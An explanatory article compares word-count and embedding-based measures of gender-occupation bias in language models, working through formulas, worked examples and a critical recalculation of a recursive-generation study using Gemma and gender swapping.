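# Agreement between word counts and embedding measures of social bias in language models

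## How bias is counted in text and measured in embeddings

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing the next word from these probabilities. Developers train a model by running it over a large body of text, called a corpus, and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. If the pronoun near "nurse" in the corpus is mostly "she", the trained model will tend to put "she" there too. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes for social groups that arise from long-standing differences in power, and lists stereotyping among the harms this covers.

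Researchers measure stereotyping in two main ways. A lexical count uses a fixed rule to score how often gendered words and occupation words occur together in text. An embedding measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that represent words or sentences, placed so that items used alike lie close together. Its score is based on the distances or angles between the embeddings of occupations and those of gendered words. Nearly all the evidence on how the two compare concerns women, men and their jobs, in English, with very little on non-binary people, other social groups or other languages.

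Word counts and embedding scores are both used as measures of "gender bias". In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) compare bias to intelligence in psychology, since neither can be observed directly and each test is only one attempt to measure it. Two good tests of the same thing should rank models or texts in roughly the same order. However, they report little or no evidence that some of the bias measures in use correlate with other bias measures or with harm in applications. How much agreement to expect depends on how each score is built.

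### Counting gendered words near occupations

Counting gender bias in text requires deciding, among other things, which words are gendered. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used eight female words (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers and daughter) and eight male words (male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his and son). It used them for an embedding measure, but the same lists also work for counting.

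The researcher also needs a list of occupations and a rule for when two words occur "together". Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, count words that appear in the same sentence. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, count the ten words on either side of the word of interest. Without a limit, "doctor" and "nurse" would occur with every gendered word in the text equally often, and both would score zero. Bordia and Bowman also tried a window with no fixed cutoff, in which a word's weight shrinks by 5 percent with each further step away. They note that narrow windows stay close to the target word, while wide ones pick up the topic of the passage.

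The simplest score is the share of gendered cases that pair an occupation with its stereotyped gender, such as "nurse" with "she" or "engineer" with "he". The researcher first labels each occupation as stereotypically female or male. If 60 of 100 cases then follow the stereotype, the share is 0.6. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this form.

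The other common score is a log ratio, and it needs no labels:

log( P(w | female) / P(w | male) )

Here P(w | female) is the proportion of female contexts that contain the word w, where a female context is a stretch of text around a female word. Suppose "nurse" appears in 30 of 1,000 female contexts and 10 of 2,000 male ones. The proportions are 0.03 and 0.005, so their ratio is 6 and the score, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 1.79. The score is positive when a word appears in a larger proportion of female contexts, negative when it appears in a larger proportion of male contexts, and zero when the proportions are equal. Dividing the raw counts, 30 by 10, would give a ratio of only 3 because it doesn't adjust for this text having twice as many male contexts.

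This log ratio is also a difference between two values of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would give:

PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as PMI(female, w) minus PMI(male, w). Each term is the logarithm of [p(w | gender) / p(w)], so the subtraction cancels p(w) and leaves the log ratio. In the example, "nurse" occurs in 40 of 3,000 contexts overall. Its PMI is 0.81 with the female words and −0.98 with the male words, so the difference is again 1.79. The score is lower in real text. Valentini and colleagues found a score of 1.316 for "nurse" in English Wikipedia, which means the word is 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones.

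A count also has a margin of error. Valentini and colleagues approximate the standard error by the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of female and male contexts that contain the word. For 30 female and 10 male contexts, the standard error is 0.37, which puts the 95 percent interval for the log ratio at roughly 1.08 to 2.51, or a ratio of 3 to 12. Forty mentions of "nurse" are therefore enough to show which gender the word leans toward, but far too few to show how strongly. If the word has no male mentions, the plain log ratio has no finite value.

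Scores from different papers may have different zero points. Bordia and Bowman's printed formula also divides each probability by the overall frequency of that gender's words, which shifts every word's score by the same constant. If male words are twice as common as female ones, the shift is 0.69. This doesn't change the ranking of occupations, but comparing the levels of these scores with Valentini and colleagues' would be misleading.

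The share and the log ratio can also disagree on the same text. Tan and Celis counted pronouns and occupations in several corpora on which developers had trained language models. In Wikipedia, 3.26 percent of the sentences with a male pronoun also had a male-dominated occupation, and 3.39 percent had a female-dominated one. For female pronouns the figures were 1.90 and 3.39 percent. Weighted by the number of sentences, that gives a stereotyped share of about 52 percent, close to balance, against about 65 percent in the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, a news corpus. But the log ratio for male-dominated occupations is −0.54 in Wikipedia and −0.47 in the news corpus, so the association between those occupations and male pronouns is slightly stronger in Wikipedia. The share is near one half in Wikipedia because male pronouns are over three times as common as female ones and occur about equally often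 with both kinds of occupation. The log ratio compares rates, so the surplus of male pronouns doesn't affect it.

The share can also err in the other direction. In a hypothetical text, 80 percent of pronouns are male and 80 percent of occupation mentions are of male-dominated jobs, with no link between the two. Chance alone would then pair "he" with a male-dominated job 64 percent of the time and "she" with a female-dominated one 4 percent of the time. The share would be 0.68, even though the log ratio of every occupation would be zero.

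### Where the occupation labels come from

Many of the labels go back to a list used in WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018). The sentences test coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a typical sentence, a secretary calls a physician and tells "him" or "her" about a new patient. WinoBias is a downstream measure, which means it scores bias from what a system does in a task. The three systems tested in the paper scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1, an accuracy score out of 100, when the right answer matched the stereotype.

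WinoBias uses 40 occupations and gives the percentage of women in each, taken from the 2017 US Current Population Survey. Women make up 2 percent of carpenters, 6 percent of drivers, 38 percent of physicians, 78 percent of teachers, 90 percent of nurses and 95 percent of secretaries. Zhao and colleagues call a pairing of pronoun and occupation pro-stereotypical when the pronoun matches the occupation's majority gender. Tan and Celis reused the list for their counts.

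Splitting occupations at 50 percent women is crude. Salespeople (48 percent women) are labelled "male" and editors (52 percent) "female", and a share calculated from these labels gives them the same weight as carpenters and secretaries. Accountants (61 percent) count as a female occupation, even if readers picture men. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) criticizes the binary framing and the fixed set of 40 occupations. It also notes that each occupation appears equally often in WinoBias, so nurses, salespeople and managers are much rarer there than in the labour force. Another team's *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), which shares its main title with the WinoBias paper, presents a similar test set, Winogender, that also ties its occupations to US employment statistics.

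Embedding studies use their own lists of occupations. Caliskan and colleagues took 50 occupations from 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Their vectors covered only single words, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that could not be shortened this way. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used 327 occupations and had ten US crowd workers judge whether each was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral.

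Employment shares and stereotype ratings can give different results as benchmarks for bias in embeddings. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared both with an embedding measure on word vectors trained on Google News. Crowdsourced stereotype ratings accounted for 66 percent of the variance in the embedding scores, and the share of women accounted for 41 percent. When both were included in one regression, only the ratings remained significant. Some disagreement between a share and an embedding measure may therefore come from the labels, because the share relies on labour-market data to define a stereotype, while the vectors seem closer to what people believe about jobs.

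### Angles and directions between vectors

Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe produce word embeddings based on which words appear near each other in a corpus. Each word is represented by a vector, typically of about 300 numbers. Garg and colleagues give the example of "France", whose vector is close to those of "Austria" and "Italy". Differences between vectors can also be meaningful. For example, "London" minus "England" is parallel to "Paris" minus "France".

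The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and |u| is the length of the vector u.

A two-dimensional example shows how embeddings can produce a bias score. Let "she" be (0.6, 0.8), "he" (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (0.28, 0.96), all of length 1. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.936, and with "he" it is 0.600. A word at (0, 1) would have a cosine of 0.8 with both, so high similarity to "she" is not by itself a sign of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "nurse" is also somewhat close to "man", since both words are about humans, and that unequal similarity to female and male words suggests bias.

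A gender direction is one way to express the inequality. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0), which points along the first axis. The projection of "nurse" on that direction, meaning how far the word's vector extends along it, is 0.28. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected their occupations on the real she-minus-he direction in the Google News vectors and found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at one end and maestro, skipper and protege at the other. The projections correlated with the crowd's ratings at 0.51.

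A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for a gender direction, since "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. So they combined the vector differences of ten pairs (she and he, daughter and son, Mary and John, and so on) into the single direction that explained most of their variation. The average absolute cosine between the 327 occupations and this direction was 0.08, where 0 would mean that every occupation was perpendicular to it.

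The Word Embedding Association Test of Caliskan and colleagues works with differences of mean similarities instead. For a word w, a set A of female words and a set B of male words, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

With one word in each set, "nurse" in the example gets 0.936 − 0.600 = 0.336. The full test compares two groups of words, such as nurse, teacher and librarian against programmer, engineer and scientist. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher reshuffles the words between the two groups many times and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

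Because the effect size divides the gap by the spread, a change to a model that halves every word's s halves both and leaves the effect size the same. A projection score on the same vectors would typically fall. An attempt to reduce bias can therefore appear to work on one embedding measure but not on another.

Using a variant of the test that handles one list of occupations at a time, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the female association of 50 occupations and the percentage of workers in them who were women. This is strong evidence that the vectors hold information about gender and work. The size of the scores is less reliable. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the association test systematically overestimates bias, and van der Wal and colleagues note that word lists with similar meanings have sometimes produced contradictory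 results.

Word frequency also affects embedding measures of bias. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) found that these measures tended to show male bias in frequent words, and still did after the words of the corpus were shuffled. Shuffling destroys every real association, so that part of the score must come from the method. Their PMI-based score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

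### Sentences, and whose vectors they are

Newer models give a word a different vector in each sentence, and can also produce one vector for a whole sentence. Researchers adapted the association test to these models by putting words into sentences with little other content, such as "This is a doctor". Tan and Celis then compared two measurements of the same models, one using the vector of the whole sentence and one using the vector of the word inside it. In a test of male and female names against occupations, GPT, an early OpenAI model, had an effect size of 1.74 with sentence vectors and 0.10 with word vectors. In a version of Google's BERT, the effect was larger with word vectors, at 0.98 compared with 0.30 for sentence vectors.

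Another method compares each sentence with two gendered prototypes. The researcher builds one prototype by embedding a set of sentences about female-associated occupations and averaging the vectors, and builds the other the same way from sentences about male-associated occupations. The researcher then checks which prototype a new sentence is closer to. Kattamuri and colleagues score generated text this way.

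Their vectors come from MiniLM, a small model that turns sentences into vectors, rather than from the model that wrote the text. Tan and Celis took vectors from inside the models they studied. Garg and colleagues used word vectors trained separately on each decade of American English, so each set describes that decade's text rather than a language model.

These choices determine which changes affect a score. A separate encoder stays fixed, so changes inside the writing model affect its score only if they change the text. The score also reflects associations the encoder learned in its own training. If the encoder places hospital scenes near women, a text about hospitals will score as female whichever model wrote it. Measuring a model's own vectors has the opposite weakness, because developers can alter them without much effect on the text. Since a lexical count measures a model's output and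 the other method measures its internal vectors, there is little reason to expect the two to match in every case.

### What each family misses

A count includes only listed words that appear inside the window. "The nurse is on maternity leave" adds nothing to the score because it contains no gendered word from Caliskan and colleagues' lists. The count also misses a story about a nurse named Emily if it never uses a pronoun, and a story that refers to a nurse only as "the person who changes the dressings". It can also include sentences that reject a stereotype. "Nobody should assume that a nurse is a she" would count as a stereotyped pair. Gallegos and colleagues raise this problem for harmful words in general, because a writer may mention them near a group in order to object to them.

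People also tend to leave the obvious unsaid. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback", so counting those phrases would make nursing look like the more male job. They present this as a reason to prefer vectors, which capture associations between words that appear in similar contexts (second-order association) as well as words that appear near each other (first-order association). The objection applies strongly to counts of two-word phrases, but much less to counts that use a proper word list and context window. Valentini and colleagues' list includes "male" and "female", and "nurse" was still clearly associated with female words in Wikipedia.

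Embeddings capture paraphrase and implication better than word counts do, but they mix gender with topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations on an axis from "softball" to "football" and found "receptionist" near the softball end. By their calculation, gender accounted for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", compared with 20 percent for "bookkeeper" and about zero for "pitcher", which is a softball position. They add that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but that sexism doesn't explain why the two words are close.

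Prototypes made from occupations are especially likely to mix topic with gender. Suppose the first axis represents gender and the second represents hospital topics. The female prototype, averaged from sentences about nurses, might be (0.6, 0.8), and the male prototype, averaged from sentences about engineers, might be (−1, 0). A sentence about a delivery of hospital beds that mentions no person would be at (0, 1). A word count would ignore this sentence, but its cosine is 0.8 with the female prototype and 0 with the male one, so the embedding measure scores it as strongly female even though its gender component is zero.

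### Gender swapping

Gender swapping, also called counterfactual or contrastive augmentation, adds a copy of each gendered text with the genders exchanged. Zhao and colleagues did this by rule. They first replaced names with neutral codes, because a plain swap would turn "John went to his house" into "John went to her house". They then asked crowd workers to rewrite gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and used the answers to build a dictionary of replacements, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", they chose between the two by part of speech. They applied the rules to all the text and trained on the original and swapped versions together. Combined with less biased word vectors, this cut their neural system's gap on the harder kind of WinoBias sentence from 27.2 points to 2.1.

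*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes a similar procedure, which in its simplest form swaps words using a fixed list of pairs. *It's All in the Name* (2019) reports that the list has 124 pairs and gives an example in which "the man cleaned the kitchen" is added to accompany "the woman cleaned the kitchen". A more careful version leaves a word unchanged if it refers to a named person, so that Elizabeth is not called a king.

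That protects the grammar but leaves names unchanged. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) warns that names can stand in for gender, and describes a later remedy that also swaps male and female first names, paired by frequency. Some swaps produce nonsense whatever the rules. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites a sentence about a woman having hot flashes during menopause, which becomes a sentence about a man having them.

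Adding a gender-swapped copy of a text balances its lexical counts, provided the swap covers every gendered word in the count. In the earlier example, "nurse" appears 30 times in 1,000 female contexts and 10 times in 2,000 male ones. With the swapped copy added, it appears 40 times in 3,000 contexts for each gender, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The share of stereotyped pairs becomes one half for the same reason. An embedding measure that takes the absolute gap between a sentence's similarities to the two prototypes is not guaranteed to fall to zero, because a sentence about a female nurse can be much closer to one prototype and its male copy much closer to the other, and the two absolute gaps do not cancel.

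## Three rounds of recursive generation scored with both measures

Kattamuri and colleagues applied a lexical count and an embedding measure to the same generated text, and the two scores changed in different ways. Their experiment used recursive generation, in which a model's outputs become the prompts for its next round of outputs. Only the text can change between rounds, whereas recursive training, as in the biography experiments of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), also changes the model's parameters.

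### From 50 prompts to 6,250

The experiment used Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model tuned to follow instructions, at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words. Each run started from 50 short seed instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". Gemma wrote five new instructions from each seed, then did the same with its own output for two more rounds. The three rounds produced 250, 1,250 and 6,250 instructions, so each seed had 125 descendants in the last round. Developers use loops like this to turn a few handwritten examples into a large training set, so it matters whether the loop amplifies a stereotype in the seeds.

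The seeds came from a list of 12 female-associated occupations (such as nurse, secretary and teacher), 12 male-associated ones (such as engineer, CEO and developer) and 20 gender-neutral prompts. The authors sampled from this list to make three seed sets with "target bias levels" of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They don't explain what these levels are a proportion of, and none of the seed sets scores exactly 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 on either measure. The numbers are best treated as labels for the low, middle and high sets.

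### The three formulas

The lexical count is a share:

count = stereotyped pairs / gendered instructions

A stereotyped pair is a pronoun (he, she, his or her) and an occupation stereotypically associated with that gender. Instructions without gendered words are counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

The embedding measure uses two prototypes, the average MiniLM vectors of the male-associated and the female-associated seeds. An instruction x counts as biased if

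|cos(x, male prototype) − cos(x, female prototype)| > 0.35

and the score is the share of all instructions that pass this test. The vertical bars remove the sign, so an instruction can pass by being close to either prototype. The authors give no reason for choosing 0.35.

For their third score, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and converts it into a probability. It predicts whether an instruction is male- or female-associated from the instruction's embedding. The score is

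|p(male) − p(female)|

The authors call this downstream bias, but "classifier score" is a more accurate name. Unlike the systems that WinoBias tests, this classifier only guesses gender from a vector, and it doesn't use Gemma to make the guess.

### How the scores moved

Kattamuri and colleagues tabulated the count and the embedding score for plain recursive generation, with no attempt to reduce bias:

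| Seeds | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Embedding | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 | +36% |
| Low | Count | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 | +71% |
| Middle | Embedding | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 | −26% |
| Middle | Count | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 | +24% |
| High | Embedding | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 | −26% |
| High | Count | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 | −1% |

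Both scores rose with the low seeds. With the middle seeds, the embedding score fell by a quarter while the count rose by a quarter. With the high seeds, the embedding score fell and the count barely changed.

The two measures give similar answers about which seed set is most stereotyped, but not about whether recursion increases stereotyping. Across the 12 pairs of scores in the table, the correlation between count and embedding score is 0.66, because the low seeds score low on both measures in every round. Subtracting each run's average leaves only the changes from round to round, and the correlation then drops to −0.14. Neither correlation is precise with so few scores.

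The two measures can move in opposite directions if the text drifts away from its starting subject. Suppose that 20 of 100 instructions contain a gendered word, 10 of those 20 are stereotyped, and 18 of the 100 pass the embedding threshold. The count is 0.50 and the embedding score is 0.18. In the next round, Gemma's output drifts toward general topics, so only 15 instructions are gendered and 13 pass the threshold, but 9 of the 15 are stereotyped. The count rises to 0.60 and the embedding score falls to 0.13. The scores for the middle seeds changed in a similar way. Both scores would be right, because there is less gendered material and a larger share of it is stereotyped. The number of gendered instructions in each round would help check this explanation, but the authors don't report it.

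### Three attempts to reduce bias

Kattamuri and colleagues compared plain generation with three alternatives. For gender swapping, they paired each gendered prompt with its opposite (their examples were "male nurse" and "female engineer"). For filtering, they removed instructions with a count-based score above 0.4. For the size-matched version, they added neutral instructions until the set was as large as the gender-swapped one, to check whether extra text alone would change the result.

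They report the classifier score for all four:

| Strategy | Low seeds | Middle seeds | High seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Size-matched | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |
| Filtered | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Gender-swapped | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

Swapping cut the average by 91 percent, from 0.207 to 0.018. Filtering helped with the low seeds, roughly doubled the score with the middle ones and had no effect with the high ones. The authors suggest that the filter discards valid data and reduces variety. The size-matched version averaged slightly worse than plain generation, which they take as confirmation that swapping works because of its content and not the added volume.

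The 91 percent figure is the fall in the average score, and the low seeds account for about three quarters of that fall. The reductions for the separate seed sets were 98.8, 93.6 and 31.6 percent, which average 75 percent. The high seeds, which would seem to need a remedy most, improved least. Their score fell from 0.057 to 0.039, a smaller change than the rise from 0.057 to 0.108 after neutral instructions were added, so the fall may be noise.

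### An equilibrium and a paradox

One of the authors' two main conclusions is that recursive generation does not inevitably increase bias. In their account, Gemma has an inherent bias level of about 0.11 to 0.13 on the embedding measure, and bias drifts towards that level whether the seeds start above or below it. They compare this to regression to the mean, and conclude that developers should try to shift the equilibrium, since adjusting the seeds would only have a temporary effect.

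They call their other conclusion the contrastive paradox. Gender swapping had by far the lowest classifier scores, but their charts show higher embedding scores for it than for the other strategies. They explain that swapping creates "two balanced semantic clusters", one for each gender. They think the distance between the clusters raises the embedding score, while the clusters' equal size makes the classifier's predictions fair. They argue that an embedding measure captures separation, not fairness, and recommend using several measures together.

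An embedding score can indeed rise while a text becomes more balanced. This doesn't depend on their data, and a small example is enough to show it.

### Ten instructions

Suppose a set of ten instructions contains six neutral ones and four about an engineer and "his" work, a CEO and "his" work, a nurse and "her" work, and a teacher and "his" work. The engineer, CEO and nurse fit the stereotype and the teacher doesn't, so the count is 3/4. If these four instructions pass the embedding threshold and the six neutral ones don't, the embedding score is 4/10.

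Now add a gender-swapped copy of each of the four. The copies include a female engineer, a female CEO and a male nurse, who all go against the stereotype, and a female teacher, who fits it. Four of the eight gendered instructions are now stereotyped, so the count falls to 4/8. If the copies also pass the threshold, the embedding score rises to 8/14, or 0.57. The same ten instructions can also go through the other two strategies:

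| Version | Instructions | Gendered | Stereotyped | Count | Embedding score | Male share minus female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Gender-swapped | 14 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Filtered | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Size-matched | 14 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the difference between the proportions of gendered instructions that are male and female. This difference helps explain the classifier score, discussed below.

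Much of the disagreement comes from the denominators. The count divides by gendered instructions, and the embedding score divides by all instructions. Adding four neutral instructions therefore lowers the embedding score from 0.40 to 0.29 without changing the count, even though the instructions about engineers and nurses stay the same. Swapping has the opposite effect because it adds only gendered instructions, so gendered material makes up more of the set.

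The test also ignores sign, so it would count both versions of the nurse instruction as biased even if swapping the pronoun moved the instruction from the female prototype to the male one.

The threshold then discards how far each margin is above or below it. The score would stay the same if every margin in a set shrank from 0.60 to 0.40, but it would drop to zero if every margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.34. The score can therefore show a large change in bias when the vectors have shifted only slightly, or no change when they have shifted a lot.

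Finally, the two scores have different neutral points. An embedding score of zero means that no instruction leans strongly towards either prototype. A count of zero means that no gendered instruction follows the stereotype. In a set where each gendered instruction pairs a pronoun with a stereotyped occupation, a count of zero would make every nurse male and every engineer female, and balance is 0.5. By that standard, the low seeds started strongly against the stereotype at 0.200, and the 71 percent increase to 0.342 roughly halved their distance from balance, from 0.300 to 0.158. The count for the middle seeds crossed 0.5 and ended slightly further from it than it began.

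The neutral point could also be below 0.5. If "gendered instructions" include some with a pronoun but no occupation from the list, those instructions add to the denominator but never to the numerator. With four such instructions out of ten, an even split of the other six would give a count of 0.3. Kattamuri and colleagues don't say how they treated these cases, so the table alone doesn't show whether a count of 0.342 is above or below the neutral point.

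### How few seeds the starting scores rest on

The remaining checks are recalculations from the published figures and are not in the paper. The authors may have answers to some of them.

The run with the high seeds was probably smaller than the paper describes. With 50 seeds, an embedding score has to be a multiple of 0.02. The scores for the low and middle seeds fit, since 0.080 is 4 out of 50 and 0.180 is 9 out of 50. The high seeds' score of 0.273 doesn't, because it falls between 13 out of 50 (0.260) and 14 out of 50 (0.280). It does match 12 out of 44, and the full list of prompts has 44 entries (12 + 12 + 20). In the next round, the published 0.241 isn't a possible share of 250 instructions, but it matches 53 out of 220, and 220 is five times 44.

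The starting counts are also consistent with this. If the target level is the share of the 50 seeds that concern gendered occupations, the low set has 5 such seeds and the middle set has 15. The high set should have 30, but the list has only 24, so the set totals 44 with the 20 neutral prompts that make up the other 40 percent. The published counts of 0.200, 0.467 and 0.542 match 1/5, 7/15 and 13/24, which have these numbers of gendered seeds as denominators.

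One simple account of the sampling therefore reproduces all six starting scores, but it is still a guess. It requires some neutral prompts to appear more than once in the low and middle sets, and averages over several draws could give the same decimals by chance. If the account is right, the 71 percent rise in the count starts from one stereotyped instruction out of five. If there had been two, the count would have started at 0.400, and the same final value would be a fall of 15 percent.

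The embedding score of the low seeds is only slightly more reliable. It starts from 4 of 50 seeds, and with 6 it would have started at 0.120 and fallen to 0.109. The thousands of instructions in the later rounds don't make it more reliable, since they all descend from the same few dozen seeds.

It is also unclear why any seeds were counted as gendered. The stated rule is based on the pronouns he, she, his and her, and "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" contains none of them. Either other seeds do contain these pronouns or the rule covers more than the paper describes. The stated rule would also miss "male nurse" unless Gemma went on to use one of the pronouns.

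### Whether the embedding score settles

The run with the high seeds ended at 0.203, well above the stated equilibrium of 0.11 to 0.13. That range simply matches the final scores of the other two runs, 0.109 and 0.134. The distance between the highest and lowest embedding scores shrank from 0.193 to 0.094, which is evidence that the three runs were converging, but not of the score at which they would settle.

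Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, offer a way to estimate the end point. They passed texts along chains of 50 steps, in which an unchanging model repeatedly rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. Then they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score:

final = I + s × start

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), whatever the starting score. The paper calls this point an attractor and 1 − s its strength.

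For the three embedding runs, the method gives s = 0.48 and I = 0.063, so the fixed point is 0.12. This is in the middle of the range that Kattamuri and colleagues propose and is the best support for their claim. The process would be slow, however. On this line, the high seeds would reach 0.161 after six rounds, 0.141 after nine and 0.131 after twelve.

However, three points are very few for fitting a straight line. A line through the low and middle seeds also has its fixed point at 0.12, but a line through the middle and high seeds has it at 0.002, which would mean that the bias on this measure almost disappears. The claim that the score settles above zero therefore depends on the low seeds, whose rise began from 4 instructions. Perez and colleagues used 20 starting texts with five chains each for every combination of model and task, and they checked fixed points estimated from the first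 10 steps against the outputs after 50.

The same calculation for the count gives a fixed point of 0.64, higher than any count in the table. The count could be moving toward that value, but more likely three points with a bend in them can't support an estimate. In either case, the equilibrium claim applies only to the embedding measure. After three rounds, the counts of the three runs still ranged from 0.342 to 0.579.

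Even a well-established fixed point could depend on the task or prompt rather than on the model alone. Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and text property they tried, including toxicity and reading difficulty. Open-ended tasks such as continuing a text had stronger attractors than rephrasing, and the position of some attractors changed with the task. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier work in which loops converge, oscillate or wander depending on the prompt and how outputs are fed back in. Kattamuri and colleagues used one model and one loop, and they don't give the prompt that turned one instruction into five. A different prompt might have produced a different "inherent" level.

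Part of the decline may come from how the prototypes were built. Each prototype is an average of seed vectors, so every gendered seed is compared with an average that includes itself, which raises its similarity. Later instructions are not included in the averages, so some fall in the score between the seeds and the first round would be expected even if the text became no less stereotyped. The effect is largest when few seeds go into each average. The paper does not specify whether new prototypes were built for each seed set. If they were, those for the low seeds might rest on two or three sentences, and the three runs would not share a scale.

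### Whether swapping raises the embedding score

The paradox holds only if swapping raises the embedding score and also lowers bias in behaviour. The paper's permutation test does not support the first claim. The test reshuffles the scores between strategies many times to see how often chance gives a difference as large as the real one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values against plain generation were 0.800 for swapping, 0.809 for filtering and 0.394 for the size-matched version. Differences this large would not be unusual if the strategies had no effect on the embedding score.

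The interpretation of this result depends on what they shuffled, which they don't specify. If they shuffled individual instructions, with 6,250 in each final set, a p-value of 0.8 means the real difference was well under one percentage point. If they shuffled the averages of whole runs, they had only a handful of values, and the test could have missed a substantial difference. The authors acknowledge that the embedding scores are "statistically indistinguishable", yet they base the paradox on the higher bars in their charts. They report no significance test for the classifier scores.

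A rise would still be unsurprising, because sentence encoders tend to respond more to what a sentence is about than to the words that qualify it. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) used sentences with controlled wording to show that cosine similarity depends more on shared noun participants than on shared verbs or long modifiers. "Describe the responsibilities of a male nurse" would then stay close to the original nurse sentence, and so to the female prototype.

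Negation is a harsher test. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) measured how often all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used encoder of the same general kind as MiniLM, rated a correct definition as closer to a term than a negated one. It scored 0.470, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Further training on synonyms and definitions raised the score to 0.980, so the weakness is not inherent to sentence vectors. But Kattamuri and colleagues used MiniLM without further training, and if it has a similar weakness, adding the single word "male" may not change a sentence's vector much.

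This suggests a simpler explanation than two gender clusters. The swapped copies stay where the originals were, near the prototypes for their occupations, and increase the number of instructions that pass the threshold. In the ten-instruction example, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.57 although the distance between male and female text did not increase.

MiniLM's own associations can also affect the score. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested off-the-shelf encoders and found strong links between occupations and gendered words. In AI21's encoder, nurse, nanny and housekeeper leaned most towards "woman" and "girl", and captain, maestro and mechanic towards "man" and "boy". The encoders sometimes differed on which gender an occupation leaned towards, and small changes in wording could affect the results. Repeating the scoring with two or three other encoders would show how much of the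 equilibrium level comes from Gemma's text.

### What the classifier score measures

With two classes, p(male) and p(female) add up to 1, so a score of 0.424 means probabilities of 0.712 and 0.288, and a score of 0.005 means 0.5025 and 0.4975. The paper doesn't state whether the authors averaged the probabilities over all instructions before taking the difference, or took the difference for each instruction and then averaged, which measures something different.

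If they averaged the probabilities first, the score mostly reflects how many instructions of each gender the classifier saw in training. Logistic regression has a constant term, and training adjusts it until the errors cancel out:

sum of (label − predicted probability) = 0

Here the label is 1 for male and 0 for female, so the average predicted probability of "male" must equal the share of male instructions in the training data. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, calls this the balance property. A set with 71 percent male instructions scores about 0.42 and a set with equal numbers of male and female instructions scores 0, however stereotyped either set is. A text in which every nurse is "she" and every engineer is "he" would score 0 if it had as many nurses as engineers.

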